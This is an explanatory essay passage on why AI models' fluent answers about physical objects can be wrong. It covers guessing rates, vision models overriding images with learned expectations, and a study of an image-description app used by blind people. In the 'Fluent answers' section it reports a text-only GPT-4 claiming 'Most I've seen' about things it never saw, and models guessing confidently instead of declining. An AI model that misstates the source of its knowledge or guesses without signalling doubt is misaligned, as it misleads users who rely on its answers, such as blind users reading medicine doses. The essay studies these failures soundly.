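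Many practical questions combine several of these. Whether the mushroom on the table is safe to eat depends on which species it is and whether that species is poisonous. People have written at length about poisonous species, so a text-only model could be reliable about them and still give dangerous advice, because its only information about this mushroom is the user's description. If the user overlooks a ring on the stem, the model can't take it into account.

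Locke's point that words can't convey a new sensation applies to how an action feels. But a description of a feeling can contain claims that anyone with the right experience can check. For example, a cook can check a model's claim that an eggshell gives way suddenly rather than gradually.

### Fluent answers and guesses

An answer's wording is a poor guide to what kind of claim it makes or how good the evidence is. An unsure person often hesitates or explains where the information came from, but a model can write just as smoothly about the back of a particular wardrobe as about a banana's usual colour.

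A text-trained model can also describe evidence it never had. In the colourfulness study by Hauptman and colleagues, text-only GPT-4 began its explanation about instruction manuals with "Most I've seen", though it had never seen any. Its description of manuals may still be accurate, since it learned from people who had seen them, but its account of how it knows is false. A reader who believes that account will treat the model's answer as an independent observation, when it is based only on what other people reported.

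Such phrases come from training. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, examined about 90,000 passages generated by two families of language models, Pythia and OLMo 2, to trace where their statements about their own "minds" come from. The stock denial was almost absent from the huge body of text the models first learned from, but common in the small set of example conversations developers used later. Šekrst draws on the philosophy of testimony for two conditions that such statements must meet to count as evidence. Roughly, the words must be about the state they report (reference), and that state must have helped produce them (causation). "Most I've seen" fails the causation condition because the model hasn't seen anything.

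A model can avoid misleading people by declining to answer when it doesn't know, but leading models differ in how often they do this. When the independent firm Artificial Analysis tested them in autumn 2026, they guessed on 4 to 59 per cent of the questions they could not answer correctly, depending on the model.

These figures are not the share of a model's answers that are wrong, which also depends on how much it knows. If a model answers a share a of all questions correctly and guesses on a share g of the rest, the share of its answers that are wrong is

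g(1 − a) / (a + g(1 − a))

Suppose two models each answer 60 per cent of questions correctly. On the remaining questions, one gives a wrong answer 59 per cent of the time and the other 4 per cent, and otherwise they decline to answer. Then 28 per cent of the first model's answers are wrong (0.236 / 0.836), compared with fewer than 3 per cent of the second's. On an obscure subject where each gets only 30 per cent right and guesses at the same rate as before, those figures rise to 58 and 9 per cent. So a model can be worth believing about bananas but not about a rare beetle, even though its tone is the same.

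The tests weren't specific to the physical world, so the rates are only a rough guide to how often a model would guess about a beetle. But they show that a model can learn from text without guessing often.

### When expectation beats the picture

An image can give a model more direct evidence about a particular object, but only if the model uses it. Frank and Allaway reported in 2025 that a vision-language model shown a photograph of a three-legged dog may answer that the dog has four legs. In their study of how models recognise broad categories such as animals and vehicles, Xu and colleagues attribute this error to general statements such as "lions have manes", which are very common in language. "Dogs have four legs" is reliable for dogs in general, but the model has applied it to a particular dog.

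Some models barely use the image when they answer questions about it. Xie and Alanwar describe a study of three models on 12 sets of questions about images, in which the models kept a large share of their answers even when the researchers obscured the images completely. Models that take sound can make a similar mistake. When the words in a recording conflicted with the voice, as when a young adult said "I am an elderly adult", 12 models followed the words 64 per cent of the time.

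Xie and Alanwar also ran their own experiments on six vision-language models, using a method from research on human perception. They showed each model a blurred marker on a ruler, along with a sentence stating a range in which the marker lay. The two sources disagreed slightly, so the answer revealed how much weight the model gave to each. An ideal observer trusts a source more when its errors are smaller. In the simplest version, the weight on the image is

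w = (1/σ²_image) / (1/σ²_image + 1/σ²_text)

where σ is the typical size of each source's errors. Suppose the image is accurate to within about 0.02 of the ruler's length and the sentence to within 0.04. Then w = 2,500 / (2,500 + 625) = 0.8. If the image puts the marker at 0.50 and the sentence puts it at 0.60, the best estimate is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.52.

All six models gave the image more weight when it was more reliable, but not by enough. For every increase of 0.5 in the ideal weight, theirs rose by only about 0.06 to 0.41. Depending on the model, between 39 and 78 per cent of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the range in the sentence. A model with an average image weight of 0.3 may therefore be giving that midpoint most of the time and using the image the rest of the time.

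That experiment put the competing information in the prompt. To test expectations learned in training, Xie and Alanwar recoloured objects in photographs, making a banana purple or a stop sign green, and asked about the colour. On clear pictures, the models gave the colour shown 64 to 79 per cent of the time. Asking about "the banana" instead of "the object" lowered the probability of that answer by only 4 to 9 percentage points. But in five of the six models, the relative effect of the name grew as the researchers removed colour from the picture. Expectations from training therefore seem most likely to mislead a model when the photograph is poor, which is also when a user most needs the model to express uncertainty.

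A model's visual input can also override language. Xie and Alanwar gave a robot-control model called OpenVLA-OFT instructions that conflicted with what it would normally do in a simulated scene. The robot carried out the new instruction 97 per cent of the time if the instruction had been the only clue to the task in training, but at most 1 per cent of the time if the arrangement of objects had also been a clue. A second robot-control model followed 28 per cent of the conflicting instructions in such scenes, so the training method matters too. Adding a sense to a model provides a way to check what it has learned, but training may not teach the model to use it.

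### Answers that the user can't check by looking

Errors of this kind matter most to people who can't easily compare the answer with the scene. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) followed 20 blind and low-vision people who used a photo-description app for two weeks in late 2024. The app, which ran on GPT-4o, gave participants a one-sentence description of each photograph they took and let them ask follow-up questions.

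The first descriptions were very good, and 91.8 per cent contained no invented details. The answers to questions were much worse. The researchers judged that 549 of the questions were answerable from the photographs.

| Response | Share of answerable questions |
|---|---|
| Correct | 56.6% |
| Incomplete, but nothing false | 6.4% |
| Partly false | 7.8% |
| Entirely false | 14.4% |
| Declined to answer | 10.8% |
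| Ignored the question or failed technically | 4.0% |

Altogether, 22.2 per cent of these questions received a wholly or partly wrong answer, or 26 per cent of those that were answered.

Users most often asked the app to read text and graphics, and its answers were wrong or partly wrong 34.6 per cent of the time. Many of the mistakes were hard to notice, such as a wrong cooking time or a medicine dose of 200 milligrams instead of 100. Refusals didn't help users spot them, because the app mostly declined to read text when the content seemed sensitive and still gave confident-sounding answers when the text was illegible.

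The study doesn't show how many of these errors came from the model relying on what is typical and how many from failing to make out the picture. One participant asked whether a piece of cheese had blue mould on it, and the app answered that none was visible, but a friend nearby saw some. The model may have relied on what cheese is usually like, or it may have missed the mould. GPT-4o is also an old model by the standards of late 2026, so the error rates may not apply to current apps.

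Participants nevertheless rated the app's information 3.76 out of 5 for trustworthiness. They usually gave low ratings after mistakes they discovered at once, by acting on the answer or asking a sighted person. Undiscovered mistakes could not lower the rating, so high average trust is weak evidence that the answers were right. Earlier research described by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues found that blind users check such answers with their other senses or with help from sighted people. They can feel whether a mug has a handle, but they need someone else, such as a pharmacist, to tell apart tablets of different doses that feel the same.
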